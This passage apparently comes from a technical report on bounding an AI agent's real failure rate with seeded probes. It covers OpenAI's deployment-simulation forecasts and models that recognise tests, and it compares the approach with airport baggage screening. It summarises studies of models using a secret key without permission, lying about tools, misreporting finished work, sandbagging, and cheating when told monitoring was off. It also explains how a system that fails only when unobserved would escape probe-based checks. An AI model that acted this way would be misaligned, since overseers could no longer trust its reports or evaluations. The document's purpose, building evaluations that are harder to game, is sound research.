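After a clean record, the first term is 3ρ/n, which is the earlier ceiling for unequal allocations written in different symbols. In an example from Bishop and Povyakalo, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five classes of demand, which supports a ceiling of 1 in 1,000. One class has only six tests, or 0.2% of the total. If that class makes up 10.2% of real demands, ρ is 51 and the ceiling rises to about 51 in 1,000, though an exact calculation gives 40 in 1,000. The 3,000 tests then give about the same ceiling as 59 tests in the same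 mix as real demands.

The operator can fix this with fairly few extra tests if it runs them in advance. With 300 extra tests for the smallest class, the ceiling rises only to about 2.3 in 1,000 under the worst shift of ten percentage points, and it doesn't rise at all if every class gets 300 extra tests.

An operator who knows each class's share of real tasks can also reweight the results, as in importance sampling, which Wiesbrock suggests for existing test cases with the wrong mix. But if no probe failed, the estimated failure rate is zero under any weights, so the operator still needs the bound.

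### Tasks that resemble no probe

More probes shrink the first term of the bound but leave ε untouched. With ρ = 2 and ε = 0.1%:

| Probes, all passed | ρp at most | Bound on q | Real failures per million tasks, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.06% | 0.16% | 1,600 |
| 100,000 | 0.006% | 0.106% | 1,060 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0006% | 0.1006% | 1,006 |
| no limit | 0 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

If 0.1% of the traffic resembles no probe, no number of probes can bring the guaranteed bound below 0.1%. At $2 per probe, increasing the number of probes from 100,000 to a million costs another $1.8 million and lowers the bound by about 5%.

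The operator has to measure ε on real tasks, and the rule of three applies here too. Suppose someone reads 3,000 randomly chosen real invoices and finds a matching type of probe for each of them. The 95% upper bound on ε is then 0.1%. (For this bound and the one on p to hold together at 95% confidence, the reader needs about 3,700 invoices.)

Dealing with the unmatched tasks directly is often easier. In the running example there are about 1,000 of them a month. If the software can recognise them, it can send them to a person. Otherwise the operator can have people grade a sample. If the software fails on none of 300 sampled handwritten invoices, its failure rate on such invoices is at most about 1%, and their contribution to the bound drops from 0.1% to 0.001%.

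How finely to divide the types is a matter of judgment. With a few broad types, nearly every real task has a matching probe, but the assumption of equal failure rates within a type becomes implausible, since a type such as "invoices" includes both typed and handwritten ones. The assumption is safer with hundreds of narrow types, but many of them will have few probes or none, which raises ρ and ε. The difference that affects failure rates may also be one that nobody recorded, such as scan resolution.

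A model can pass a narrow test every time and still misbehave on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, gives an example. OpenAI gave the model very difficult hacking exercises and planted vulnerable services next to them. Astra could have cheated by attacking these services, which it had no permission to do, but it never did. OpenAI cautioned that this didn't show Astra would respect every boundary in real settings. When OpenAI had the model redo the last step of 54,218 ordinary coding tasks from its own staff, a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34. In one of these, Astra was investigating duplicate notifications when it extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages without asking.

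### OpenAI's deployment simulation

The most direct check of the transport assumption is to compare a failure rate measured in testing with the later rate in real use. Williams and colleagues did this at OpenAI for models in the GPT-5 series. Their method, deployment simulation, replays real conversations with a new model before release and uses an AI grader to look for misbehaviour. The conversations aren't seeded tasks and the grader has no answer key, but the method is still relevant to probes because it compares the same failures in testing and in real use.

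1. Draw conversations at random from the traffic of the current model, and cut each one off after a randomly chosen message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Have an AI grader label the reply for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast.
4. After the release, run the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

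The GPT-5.4 analysis covers 20 categories. Eleven concern disallowed or harmful content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence. The others include lying about tool results and claiming that unfinished work is done. In total, including retrospective studies of earlier releases, the data comprise about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026, about 700,000 of them from GPT-5.4.

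They registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team therefore made all the main forecasts without seeing the outcomes, but made some of them after the release.

The forecast and realised rates both rely on the same grader. If it misses half of all lies in both simulation and real use, the forecast will look accurate even though both rates are too low. The comparison therefore tests whether a rate measured in simulation carries over to real use, but it doesn't test the grader's accuracy.

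OpenAI also excluded business accounts, API access, and conversations with attached files from the traffic. The traffic would therefore include none of the work of an invoice agent that reads attachments through the API.

### Forecast and realised rates

Across 60 combinations of a category and a release, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the realised rate. The median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research. These are some of the GPT-5.4 results, in cases per 100,000 replies:

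| Category | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Realised for GPT-5.4 | Realised ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | 0.92 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

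The forecast for lying about tools is impressive because it correctly predicted that the rate would triple. The worst miss is calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Its rate was predicted to fall sharply but more than tripled. The forecast rate of 1.7 per 100,000 rests on about three cases in about 200,000 replayed conversations, but chance can't explain the gap, because the realised rate would have produced about 70 cases in the same number of conversations.

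The correlation between forecast and realised rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the categories range from a few cases per 100,000 to several hundred, and any forecast that separates common categories from rare ones will score well. On the published GPT-5.4 rates alone, the simulation has a correlation of 0.88, while assuming that every rate stays the same as for GPT-5.2 gives 0.87.

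The "no change" forecast was the hardest for the simulation to beat. Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would do better, and they tested this by scoring how surprising the actual counts were under each forecast. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average, so the test did not support their prediction (p = 0.66). The p-value had been 0.20 before they corrected a copying error in one of the GPT-5.2 rates.

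The simulation's forecast was closer than "no change" in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. This result is less useful because nobody knows before a release which rates will change.

The simulation was much better at forecasting the direction of large changes. For disallowed content, a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases across three releases, and the simulation got the direction right in 12. Across all categories, it was right for 84% of large changes. OpenAI's usual test, a set of challenging prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave, got 7 of the 13 right. Three of its six misses were for extremism, where neither the old nor the new model failed on any of the prompts, so the results could not indicate a direction. For smaller changes, both methods were close to guessing, with the simulation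 right in 8 of 14 cases and the challenging prompts in 9.

The simulated changes tended to be too small, though. In 10 of the 12 cases where the simulation got the direction right, the real change was larger. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, for example, hateful output rose from 12.2 to 20.2 per 100,000 in the simulation and from 11.4 to 38.0 in real use. Some of this gap is expected because the cases were picked for their large real changes. Still, if an operator's probe failure rate rises by two thirds, the real rate may have risen by more.

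Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation's GPT-5.4 forecasts with rates estimated from the challenging prompts. The simulation was better in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), but they don't count this as confirmation because they had corrected an error in the prompt-based estimates after seeing the outcomes.

### The environment mattered more than the mix

To find out where the errors came from, Williams and colleagues ran a second simulation, in which GPT-5.4 replayed its own conversations instead of GPT-5.2's. This gives three rates to compare:

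- The second simulation and real use have the same model and the same conversations, so a difference between them comes from the environment.
- The two simulations have the same model and the same environment, so a difference between them comes from the mix of conversations.
- The first simulation and real use differ in both, which gives the full forecast error.

The environment mattered far more for the largest errors. The worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 with a perfect environment. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight.

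Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating the replies with different software from what serves real users, which they have since fixed. Tools are a more lasting problem. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls to tools that read or change files, databases and websites, and giving an unreleased model access to the live versions could cause the harm that the test is meant to forecast.

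Researchers tried replacing the tools with a language model that makes up plausible responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. An AI judge then compared pairs of real and simulated sessions and had to pick the real one. With a basic simulator, the judge mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the simulator also had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. The original session helped partly because it contained real breakdowns, such as a service that was briefly unavailable. Unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave, so a test environment in which every tool works can make a model look better than it is.

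The environment has improved since then, but not everywhere. In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) still called the method experimental and acknowledged "sometimes significant biases". In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that the environment's median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as deception. Chance could explain most of the errors for disallowed content, but not several of the errors for misaligned behaviour.

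For seeded probes, the balance is probably the reverse, with the mix of tasks causing larger errors than the environment. Probes run in the live system, with the same software and mostly the same tools, so the environment should cause smaller errors than in a simulation. The exceptions are the parts that the operator has to fake, such as a supplier that doesn't exist or a payment that must not go through. OpenAI drew its conversations from real traffic, but someone has to invent probes such as a forged invoice, so OpenAI's figure of 2.5 for errors from the mix is likely to be too optimistic for them.

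Both kinds of error can enter the bound as one more factor. If the agent fails at most κ times as often on real tasks of a type as on probes of that type, then

q ≤ κρp + ε

The operator can calculate ρ from the traffic, but κ has to come from a comparison with real failures.

### Replaying old public conversations

A test with WildChat, whose conversations date from 2023 and 2024, gives some idea of how much an outdated mix of conversations reduces accuracy. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of the conversations with each of three GPT-5 models and compared the rates of misbehavior with those in real use. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's own recent conversations. They also used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, and were right 63.9% of the time.

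Sheahan and Carroll studied five models and found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, which is surprisingly good given the age of the conversations. An outsider without access to a company's traffic could use such forecasts to tell common failures from rare ones, but not to certify that a failure rate is below a given limit.

The forecasts were far worse for six categories connected with agentic work, such as misrepresenting completed work and lying about tools. Sheahan and Carroll report that the errors in these categories were about 37 times those in the others. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 across all eight categories of misaligned behaviour, which include these six, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size. Their suggested explanation is plausible, because long tasks with tools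 are almost absent from the sampled conversations. About two thirds of the conversations have at most two messages from the user, and 3% consist of a single greeting. In terms of the bound, this makes ε large for failures that arise only in long tasks with tools.

The mix of probe types can also go out of date within weeks. In OpenAI's traffic, the rate for a typical category varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Changes to the models' instructions may have caused some of this variation, but Williams and colleagues concluded that they would probably have done better using only the most recent conversations. An operator who set the shares of probe types a year ago should measure the traffic again.

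### Failures that occur once in ten million conversations

None of these comparisons covers very rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, so it is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance that it appears at least once is about 10%, and raising that to 95% would take 30 million simulated conversations.

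They suggest importance sampling for such failures, but add that it won't help if a new model can do things users never asked the old one to do, because no old conversation would bring out the failure. OpenAI still relies on deliberate attacks and targeted tests for such risks.

There is no evidence on how well failure rates of 1 in a million carry over from tests to real use. The accuracy figures come from failures that occurred at rates of about 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 300, and the errors were often largest for the rarer ones.

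### Choosing a multiplier

For GPT-5.4, the realised rate was at most twice the forecast in 15 of the 20 categories, at most 3.6 times in 19, and 21 times in the remaining one. Without better evidence, a user could therefore start with κ = 4 for ordinary failures, provided the probes closely resemble recent real tasks. With 10,000 clean probes in the right mix, this raises the ceiling on the real failure rate from 3 to 12 in 10,000, plus ε. A multiplier of 21 would raise it to 63 in 10,000.

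A factor of four covered 19 of 20 categories, but that does not make it a 95% guarantee. If the categories were independent draws, one miss in 20 would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to 22%. These results also come from a different method and from one release of one company's chatbot. However, the errors include the chance variation in OpenAI's forecasts, which the ceiling of 3 in 10,000 already allows for, so multiplying that ceiling by four counts some of the uncertainty twice.

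No single multiplier suits all types of failure. Lying about tools and calculator hacking both involve tools and deceiving the user, yet one forecast was almost exact and the other was off by a factor of 21. It would have been hard to tell from the descriptions alone which forecast would be accurate. For failures that depend on live tools or outside systems, a factor of 20 is a more cautious default than 4. No multiplier is enough for failures that arise only in tasks without matching probes.

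The operator would do better to measure κ. Suppose the company checks 20,000 real invoices against its suppliers' own statements and finds that the agent mishandled 60, while it failed on 20 of 20,000 probes in the same mix. Then κ is 3, with a 95% interval from about 1.8 to 5. If the company checked only for double payments, the result applies only to those. The method also requires failures that are common enough to count, so for the rarest ones the operator has to use the κ of a related, more common failure and hope that the two values are similar.

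The probes and the grader must stay the same between the two counts. OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, but by July it had changed its simulation so much that it could no longer fairly compare those forecasts with the actual rates.

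## When the system can tell a probe from real work

An agent that recognises a forged invoice may handle it with more care than a real one. Its record on probes will then be better than its record on real work, even if the operator has matched the mix of tasks and the environment perfectly. The size of the gap depends on how many probes the agent recognises and how much more careful it becomes.

### The recognition model

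Suppose the system recognises a probe with probability d and mistakes a real task for a probe with probability f, which is separate from the grader's false-alarm rate. Suppose also that it never fails on tasks it takes for probes, and fails at rate u on the rest, whether they are probes or real tasks.

1. The system fails a probe only if it hasn't recognised it, so p = (1 − d)u.
2. It fails a real task only if it hasn't mistaken it for a probe, so q = (1 − f)u.
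3. Dividing the second equation by the first removes u, which the operator can't observe.

The result is

q = p(1 − f)/(1 − d)

After a clean record p is at most about 3/n, so with f near zero

q ≤ 3/(n(1 − d))

Only n(1 − d) of the probes count. With 10,000 probes and no failures:

| Share of probes recognised, d | Effective probes | Ceiling on q | Real failures per million tasks, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
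| 0 | 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 0.06% | 600 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 3% | 30,000 |

At d = 0.9, getting the ceiling back down to 0.03% takes 100,000 probes, which cost $200,000 at $2 each. Making probes more convincing helps most when the system recognises nearly all of them. Lowering d from 0.99 to 0.98 doubles the effective number of probes, while lowering it from 0.50 to 0.49 adds only 2%.

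Recognition also delays the discovery of new faults. At a probe share of 1%, a fault causes 100 real failures on average before the first failed probe if the system recognizes no probes, and 1,000 if d is 0.9. In the earlier cost example, the cheapest probe share rises from 1.6% to 5%.

Suspicion does no harm if the system suspects probes and real tasks equally often. If it takes half of the probes and half of the real tasks for probes, then d = f = 0.5, and q equals p.

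Recognition can shrink the effective sample further when probes reuse templates. If d is 0.9 because the agent recognises 90 of 100 templates, the 1,000 remaining probes come from only ten templates. With an intra-class correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 92 independent probes.

### Partial care and selective failure

The assumption of perfect care is often too pessimistic. An agent that can't read handwriting will fail on a handwritten invoice whether or not it suspects a probe. Let a be the failure rate when the system believes someone is checking, divided by the rate when it doesn't. The multiplier between p and q is then

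(1 − f(1 − a))/(1 − d(1 − a))

When f is near zero, this ratio can't exceed 1/a. For example, if the agent recognises every probe but still fails on them half as often as it otherwise would, the real failure rate is only twice the probe failure rate.

The assumption that u is the same for probes and real tasks is more dangerous, because it can be too optimistic. Suppose the system fails only when it is very sure that nobody is checking. If 1 in 1,000 probes makes it that sure, only ten of the 10,000 probes can reveal a failure. If none does, p is zero whatever q is, and no number of probes gives a bound. The real tasks that make the system that sure then belong to ε, the share of real work that resembles no probe. If they make up 20% of the traffic, a clean record can't rule out a real failure rate of 20%.

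### Recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it

A model may be able to identify a test when asked, mention in its reasoning that it is being tested, or behave differently because it recognises the test. Only a change in behaviour biases probe results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Nayan and colleagues that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently.

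A model's answers are a poor guide to whether it can tell a test from real use. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. For every model, a simple classifier could partly separate test prompts from real users' prompts using the model's internal activations. But an AI judge found signs of awareness, even weak ones, in at most 6.1% of any model's answers to 1,000 prompts from an honesty test. The classifier's scores hardly predicted which answers contained those signs.

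A model can behave differently on tests even when its reasoning doesn't mention testing. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to write code in a slightly different style when a task looked like a test. They then resampled one model's reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of testing. The difference in style between tests and real use was still 7 percentage points, and in a smaller model it was 65.

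Conversely, a model can mention a test without changing its behavior. Knecht and colleagues, whom *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also cites, found that such mentions have little effect on what reasoning models do.

### OpenAI's measurements on GPT-5.2

In their June 2026 paper, Williams and colleagues also compared how often GPT-5.2's transcripts from real use, replayed conversations and ordinary evaluations looked like tests. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 judged whether each transcript was a test. Other AI monitors searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for any reasoning about oversight, such as how someone would grade the answer.

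| Source of transcripts | Classed as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on a task | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| MonorepoBench (coding) | 99.5% | 0% | 16.9% |
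| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (questions) | 98.9% | 0% | 0.8% |

Obvious format features, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py, made most of the tests recognizable. The real traffic mistaken for tests mostly came from users who were trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with schoolwork.

If f is the 5.38% and d is the figure for replayed conversations, the multiplier is 0.997, so recognition would barely bias a forecast. For OpenAI-Proof QA, the most convincing of the ordinary evaluations, the multiplier would be about 85 if GPT-5.2 never failed when it recognised a test. For the scheming tests it would be in the thousands. But it would be about 1.4 if d were only the 26.8% of cases in which the model mentioned an alignment test. The multipliers vary so much that the operator can't choose one without knowing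 whether the model acts on what it recognises.

The detector also had an advantage over a model at work, because it read the whole transcript afterward and was asked a direct question about it. A model at work has seen only part of the transcript and may never consider the question.

### When belief changes behaviour

The simplest experiment is to tell a model that it is being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, had 20 models play a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Each model rated 32 scenarios ten times, with and without one added sentence: "You are tested for alignment with human values". Adding the sentence lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and lowered it for every model. The chance of winning had the most influence on the ratings for 17 models without the sentence, but civilian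 casualties had the most influence for 12 models with it.

*HarvestBench* (2026) tested whether agents in a game would accept a loss to avoid killing animals. When the briefing said the game was an evaluation, Claude Sonnet 5 killed 10% of the animals instead of 19%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no significant change. When the briefing said the treatment of animals counted towards the score, both models killed fewer than 1%. For Sonnet, the first briefing corresponds to a multiplier of at most 1.9 and the second to one of more than 19. Knowing which mistake a probe is meant to catch may therefore matter much more than suspecting a probe.

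These results don't establish that the models were acting to please a grader, because a sentence about human values also tells a model what the user cares about. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) points out that a model that learns its grader prefers a certain coding style may infer that the user prefers it too. The paper addresses this by giving the model conflicting beliefs about what the grader and other people want, then checking whose preferences it follows.

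OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Schoen and Nitishinskaya, tracks reasoning about oversight through the training of o3. During a stage that trained only capabilities, the share of alignment tests in which o3 reasoned that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. In one version of one test, o3 was told that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, and in a second version, that scoring below the threshold would. Reasoning about the evaluation increased during training only in the first version, where o3 had a reason to do badly on purpose. Between the end of the capabilities-only stage and release, misbehaviour in this test rose from 1.7% to 10.8% of samples.

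But o3 didn't always behave better when it thought about oversight. In a test that tempted it to falsify a log, it reasoned about oversight in 54.9% of samples and misbehaved in 95.2%. For the released model, the figures were 2.7% and 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet say whether the model had acquired better motives or had stopped writing this reasoning down. They warn that if the model behaves well because it believes it is being monitored, it will do so only where it believes that.

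In *Propensities Please* (October 2026), Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues tested what happens when a model finds such a belief more credible. They asked Kimi K2.6 to answer data-analysis questions, either plain or with a note that a high score would count as a sign of dangerous abilities. The model deliberately underperformed on 43% of the questions with the note and on none of the plain ones. After they trained it on invented documents that supported the note, deliberate underperformance rose to 96% with the note and stayed at zero without it.

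In a second experiment, the model DeepSeek V3.1 was given coding tasks in which it could pass all the tests only by cheating. When the prompt claimed that monitoring was down, it cheated in 16% of attempts, and in 58% after training on documents that supported the claim. It never cheated when the prompt said that monitoring was active, or when its reasoning expressed doubt about the outage.

Haroen and colleagues instructed both models to pursue a hidden goal and conceal it. None of the 13 unmodified models they tried first behaved this way. So the experiments show how strongly a belief can control a system that is disposed to act on it, but not how common such systems are. The first experiment also reverses the usual bias, because an agent that does worse when it believes someone is measuring it will fail more often on probes than on real work.

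For an ordinary agent with no sign of such a disposition, partial care seems a more reasonable assumption than perfect care. But the evidence comes from fairly common behaviour, not from failures that occur once in 10,000 tasks.

### Estimating d

An operator can estimate both error rates with a discriminator, a model that tries to tell probes from real tasks.

1. Collect probes and real tasks that the same system handled in the same period, with similar proportions of each task type.
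2. Remove anything the system couldn't see, such as the grade.
3. Show them one at a time, in random order, to a separate copy of the system, and ask whether each is a probe.
4. The share of probes it identifies is an estimate of d, and the share of real tasks it mistakes for probes is an estimate of f.

Showing a discriminator a probe and a real task side by side and asking which is the probe is a useful check on realism, but its accuracy alone doesn't determine both d, the share of probes it suspects, and f, the share of real tasks it suspects. If the discriminator either suspects a task or doesn't, and guesses when it can't separate the two, its accuracy is (1 + d − f)/2. An accuracy of 89% could mean that d is 0.78 and f is zero, for a multiplier of 4.5. It could also mean that d is 1 and f is 0.22, in which case the probes give no bound under the assumption of perfect care.

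The estimate of the multiplier is imprecise when d is high. If the discriminator identifies 990 of 1,000 probes, the estimate is about 100, but its 95% upper confidence bound is about 184, even if f is zero.

A poor discriminator makes any probe look realistic. Williams and colleagues therefore tested their simulated tools over eight rounds, alternately improving the simulator and the judge that had to spot it. The wording of the question given to the discriminator matters too. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models in *EvalDetectBench* to classify 746 transcripts from tests and real use. The chance that a model rated a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use ranged from 76% to 89%. Questions that worked well for one model could work badly for another, so they used a separate sample to choose the best set of questions for each model.

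They also found that all the models they compared rated Claude's real coding sessions as less test-like than those of GPT and Gemini models. The difference remained even after another model regenerated up to the last nine messages. An operator should therefore avoid comparing one model's probe sessions with another model's real sessions. OpenAI's replay test avoided this problem because GPT-5.2 replayed its own conversations, but a forecast for a new model has to use an older model's conversations.

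Li and colleagues treat a model's ability to recognise tests when asked as an upper bound on its ability to do so unprompted, since a model that fails when asked is unlikely to succeed unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which they didn't test. Asking may also make a model more suspicious, and more so for some transcripts than for others. Most importantly, d is an average, so the discriminator can't show whether the system recognises the particular probes on which it would otherwise fail.

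The operator can run a separate experiment to measure whether believing a task is a probe changes how often the system fails. The operator tells the system about a random half of the probes and compares the failure rates of the two halves. *Value Leakage* (2026) did something similar by adding a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation, which greatly reduced the influence of the models' own values on their answers. The paper argues that the models had not already been acting on hidden recognition of the evaluation, because the note would then have changed nothing. If the failure rates don't differ, the system may be indifferent to checks or may already have recognised the unannounced probes. For rare failures, this comparison also needs as many probes as one between two periods.

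### Making probes harder to recognise

The best starting point for a probe is a real task. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, summarised real coding sessions from the UK's AI Security Institute and had models carry out the same tasks in a simulated environment. Models then saw a real and a simulated session side by side and had to pick the simulated one. Most did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time.

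The same environment was much less convincing when the task gave the model an opportunity to sabotage safety research. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* likewise found that recognition depended on how plausible the task was, not how realistic the scenario was. A seeded probe runs in the real system, so the task is probably the main giveaway there too. Souly and colleagues point out that a suspicious task does no harm if real work contains the same kind of task, because the system will be just as suspicious of it there. For planted duplicates, the operator should therefore estimate f from real duplicates rather than ordinary invoices, though few operators will have enough real duplicates to do this well.

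A copy of the system can also help revise the probes. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, had an AI model stage alignment tests. At each step it drafted several possible actions, revised them after criticism from a copy of the model under test, and used the one the copy judged most realistic. Without this process, the four models under test judged a staged session more realistic than a real one 1% to 14% of the time. With it, the range was 6% to 26%, so the models could still usually tell staged sessions from real ones.

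The revised sessions also strayed further from what they were meant to test. GPT-5.5's criticism reflected that purpose in only about 9% of cases, compared with 49% for Claude Opus 4.8's. An invoice probe could go wrong in the same way, because the easiest way to make a planted duplicate look natural is to change it until it is no longer a duplicate. The operator needs to recheck the answer key after every revision.

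Retiring templates limits what a system can learn from repetition, for example if it has a memory or the operator trains it on its own logs. This is fairly cheap. In the earlier template example, retiring a $200 template after ten uses instead of 30 raises the cost per effective probe from $34 to $42. Using a $10 template only once raises the cost from $5.50 to $12.

The operator can decide how soon to retire a template by showing the discriminator a few used probes as labelled examples and measuring how much better it gets at spotting the rest. New templates may still show the habits of the person or program that wrote the old ones, so it is worth testing some from the next batch too.

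## Known-answer probes in airport baggage screening

Airports have tested the transport assumption on human screeners, who search X-ray images of cabin bags. Software sometimes adds a picture of a weapon to an image as a probe. The same screeners also face covert tests, in which someone recruited by the airport tries to get a real prohibited item past them. Comparing the two sets of results shows whether screeners who do well on probes also do well with real objects. Covert tests are still staged, but real attackers are far too rare to use for this comparison.

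### How threat image projection works

The method, known as threat image projection, has these steps:

1. Software picks 1–4% of bags and adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife, bomb or other prohibited item at a random position in the image.
2. The screener presses a button on spotting anything suspicious.
3. If the software had added a threat, a message immediately tells the screener so, and the screener checks the bag again without the picture.
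4. If it hadn't, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives.
5. If the screener misses the picture, another message points that out.

A screener's hit rate is the share of probes they find, or 1 − p in the notation used so far. EU rules require extra training for screeners with low hit rates, and some airports also reward or penalise staff based on their results.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed four years of records from one European airport, ending in June 2019. The 728 screeners faced 1,199,838 probes, which appeared in 2.9% of bags. The probe images came from two libraries of about 1,000 each, and the airport replaced at least 10% of them every year. At the average rate of 345 probes per half-year, a screener would have seen about 2,760 over the four years, and must therefore have seen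 many images more than once, though in different bags.

### How many probes it takes to rank screeners

Airports use hit rates to decide which screeners need training, so they need to know how far a difference in hit rates reflects a real difference between people. Psychologists call this reliability:

reliability = variance of true hit rates / (variance of true hit rates + error variance)

If the reliability is 0.7, 70% of the variance in measured hit rates comes from real differences between screeners and 30% from chance. Buser and colleagues cite 0.7 as the usual minimum for a first indication and recommend at least 0.8 when the result has consequences for an individual.

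Nobody can observe true hit rates, so they split each screener's probes at random into two comparable halves and calculated how strongly the two hit rates correlated across screeners. They repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the correlations. The Spearman–Brown formula, which dates from 1910, then predicts the reliability of a longer test:

r₂ = k r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) r₁)

Here r₁ is the reliability of the original test and r₂ that of a test k times as long. The denominator is the design effect, with screeners in place of templates. In one analysis, 50 probes gave a reliability of 0.43. By the formula, 100 probes would give 0.60 and 200 would give 0.75. The formula matched the measured reliabilities well, even though no two screeners see the same set of images.

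| Reliability | Probes per screener, first half-year | Probes per screener, last half-year | Screeners with too few probes, last half-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 | 53% |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 | 82% |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 | 100% |

The number of probes needed for a reliability of 0.7 doubled because screeners became more alike. The average hit rate rose over the four years, and as more screeners approached 100%, the differences between them shrank faster than the measurement error did. The screeners may have improved, or they may have learned to recognize the pictures, and the data can't separate the two explanations. According to Buser and colleagues, reliability for cabin baggage never exceeded 0.58 in an earlier study, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005), which gave high hit rates as one possible explanation.

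One recommendation is for airports to replace the easiest pictures when the average hit rate approaches 90%. This makes screeners easier to rank but makes hit rates from before and after the change hard to compare.

### Why 100 probes are not enough for a rare failure

About 100 probes can rank screeners because screeners miss many of them. A screener with a 90% hit rate misses about ten in 100, so one who misses 20 is noticeably worse. But 100 probes are too few to tightly bound the rate of a rare failure. Even if a screener found every one, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate would be 3%.

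Reliability also depends on how much the failure rates of the people or systems differ, which doesn't affect an upper bound. If every copy of an invoice agent had the same failure rate, 1 in 1,000, the reliability would be zero however many probes the operator ran, because there would be no differences to measure. The operator could still use the probes to bound the failure rate. If the operator instead had many different agents, with failure rates that averaged 1 in 1,000 and had a standard deviation of 0.5 in 1,000, ranking them with a reliability of 0.7 would take about 9,300 probes per agent.

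### Probes compared with real objects

Buser and colleagues used 1,184 covert tests in which the item was in a bag to find out whether hit rates on probes predict the detection of real objects. Screeners found the item in 79% of these tests. For each test, the researchers calculated the screener's hit rate on probes from the half-year before and the half-year after. They also adjusted for the type of item, checkpoint, X-ray machine and test difficulty.

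Screeners who were better at finding probes were also better at finding real items. A screener whose hit rate on probes was one standard deviation higher had about 1.46 times the odds of passing a covert test (95% interval about 1.25 to 1.72). The paper's table gives 1.463 and its text gives 1.481, but only 1.463 agrees with the coefficient in the table. If an average screener finds 79% of real items, one a standard deviation better on probes finds about 85%, and one a standard deviation worse finds about 72%.

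This is good evidence that the probes measure something relevant, but it comes from one airport. Earlier evidence was mixed. A 2017 study by Mitroff and others, which Buser and colleagues summarise, found a correlation of 0.31 between probe and covert-test results in one dataset and none in another.

The absolute hit rate carried over less well from probes to real items. Screeners found a larger share of the probes, and Buser and colleagues warn against expecting a screener who finds 90% of probes to find 90% of actual threats. The average hit rate on probes was below 90% in each of the first five half-years and higher later. If it was 85% over the whole period, screeners missed real items 1.4 times as often as probes, and if it was 90%, 2.1 times as often. These ratios correspond to the multiplier κ for AI systems.

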